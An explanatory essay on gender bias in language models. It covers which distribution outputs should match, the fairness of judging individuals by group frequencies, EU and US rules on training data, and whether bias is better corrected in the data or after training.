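Language models have a similar problem when people use them for decisions. They are trained to predict the next word in a body of text, so a model may be very good at predicting how people write about nurses and still be bad at identifying which applicant would make a good nurse.

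### Which distribution to match

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from comparing their outputs with different things. A suitable comparison depends on the task.

| Task | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| Say what share of American nurses are women | Labour statistics |
| Continue a novel written in 1950 | Fiction from that period |
| Invent a nurse for a new story | A chosen mix, since there is no fact to match |
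| Rank applicants for a nursing job | Each applicant's qualifications |

Accuracy is the obvious aim when a user wants a description of the world. For example, Jessica says a model should probably associate yoga more with women than with men, because more women do it. She adds that even offensive associations can be worth keeping for what they reveal about stereotypes or history. A historian who asks how people in 1950 wrote about nurses needs the real frequencies, even where they are lopsided.

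One reader's comment under Jessica's post gives the example of asking a model for 100 successful chief executives. An answer with 85 men would match the reader's figure for the largest American companies but not the ideal of equality. The reader adds that nobody would want a model to report that South Africa has no murders just because that would be ideal. People want facts in some answers and aspirations in others, and a model often cannot determine which a request calls for.

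Another reader replies that the training text reflects neither, because it is whatever was available. This is a serious problem for the view that developers should leave a model's probabilities alone. A model that matches Dolma, for example, understates women's share of managers. Anyone who wants a model to be accurate about the world therefore has a reason to change this one.

Decisions based on accurate figures about the world may still be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* raises the question of whether people who build algorithms only have to use accurate and representative data, or should also worry about how accurate data can perpetuate unfairness. If past discrimination kept women out of a profession, a hiring model that favours men because most past employees were men may reflect the past accurately and still help prolong the discrimination.

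### Judging a person by a group's frequency

Rudolph and colleagues distinguish three ways a generalisation about a group can lead to a biased judgement of one of its members, using the example of an invented colleague called Jan.

The generalisation may be false. Bob helps Jan join a video call because she is elderly, but elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else. Better data would correct the generalisation.

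A true generalisation may also stop holding when circumstances change. If elderly people in the United States were bad with computers but those in Europe were excellent, the American generalisation would be misleading about Jan, an elderly person who has just arrived from Europe. A model has the same problem when it is used on people unlike those in its training data.

Finally, the generalisation may be both true and robust. Suppose Bob leaves Jan out of a basketball team because women are on average shorter than men, without looking at how she plays. More accurate statistics would not answer her complaint that Bob should have judged her on her own ability.

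This example shows when such complaints are strongest. Suppose 20% of the men and 5% of the women who want to join a team are good enough. Good players pass a trial 90% of the time and others pass 10% of the time, so each pass multiplies the odds that a player is good enough by nine. The table gives the probability that a man or woman who passes every trial they take is good enough, assuming the trials are independent.

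| Trials passed | Man | Woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 1 | 69% | 32% | 37 points |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 14 points |
| 3 | 99.5% | 97.5% | 2 points |

The gap is widest when there is some evidence about the individual but not much. If a man and a woman have each passed one trial, a coach who accepts anyone above 50% takes the man and rejects the woman. The probabilities are correct, but the woman can fairly say that her sex decided the outcome. If the coach ignored sex, and equal numbers of men and women applied, the estimate after one pass would be 56% for both. The coach would accept both, and about two thirds of the women accepted would not be good enough.

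A second trial largely removes the dilemma, because the coach then accepts both players without ignoring any information. Relying on group frequencies is hard to justify when more evidence is easy to get. But when more evidence is difficult or impossible to get, as with predictions of future crime, someone has to choose between making less accurate decisions and treating people with the same record differently.

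Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. Hedden mentions the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in 1995. A woman gave him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Even if most of the black men at the club were staff, it seems objectionable to assume that he was.

### Rules in the European Union and the United States

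Lawmakers have also disagreed about when to change what a model learns from its data. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

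The requirements to use representative data and to correct bias can conflict. Data that accurately represent an imbalanced workforce contain the same imbalance, so a developer may meet the first requirement and still have a bias to correct.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, these models should answer factual questions truthfully and be ideologically neutral. Developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into their outputs unless the user asks for the judgements or can readily see them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as such an ideology, and criticises an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini did.

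The European law makes developers responsible for biases they leave in the data, while the American order mainly targets deliberate changes. The two need not conflict on a factual question, such as the share of nurses who are women. The order is harder to apply to an invented nurse, who has no true sex for the model to report. A developer who keeps the 90% skew from the training text is also making a choice, though a less visible one than deliberately shifting it to 50%. Article 10 of the European law would usually not apply to a tool that only writes stories, because such a tool is not high-risk.

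### Where to intervene

The examples of biased AI in the Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) involve different kinds of failure, though campaigners often present biased AI as a single problem. The paper, a work of advocacy, traces harms in areas from lending to deepfakes to a common source. It argues that systems learn from an unequal past, encode stereotypes, make bias look objective, and amplify it when their outputs become training data for later models.

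A lender's pricing model rated women as riskier than their repayments justified, and two criminal-justice tools overstated women's risk relative to men's. Both are failures of group calibration, which even defenders of accurate prediction should want to correct. When language models asked for an "intelligent" person mostly produce men, the dispute is about which reference distribution the output should match. Fake sexual images of real women are a misuse of image generators, and would remain a problem even if every model were trained on perfectly balanced data. The institute concludes that these problems need different remedies, and mentions more representative data, new prediction targets, limits on use and independent testing.

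The claim that feedback, or training on text from earlier models, makes an imbalance grow depends on how people generate that text. If a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 produces text by plain sampling, a second model trained only on that text will again learn about 90%. At a temperature of 0.7, the share of "she" rises to 96% in the first model's text, and to 99% in the second's if it uses the same setting. So feedback makes an imbalance grow if something else, such as decoding, already amplifies it.

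In their position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers rely too much on corrections after training. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that mostly depicted chief executives as white men. OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which made the images more varied but left the model's associations unchanged. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study how a bias develops, so that they can predict it early, rebalance the data during training, and eventually design training that avoids it.

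Unlike Resnik's proposal, this one keeps the usual training objective and changes the data. It could work, since reweighting the nurse sentences can move the loss-minimising probability for "she" to 0.5. However, a model trained this way would underestimate the share of women when a user wanted a realistic description of nurses, unless the context made clear which kind of answer the user wanted. Changing the training data may have a more lasting effect than post-training, but developers would have to choose the reference distribution before they knew how people would use the model.
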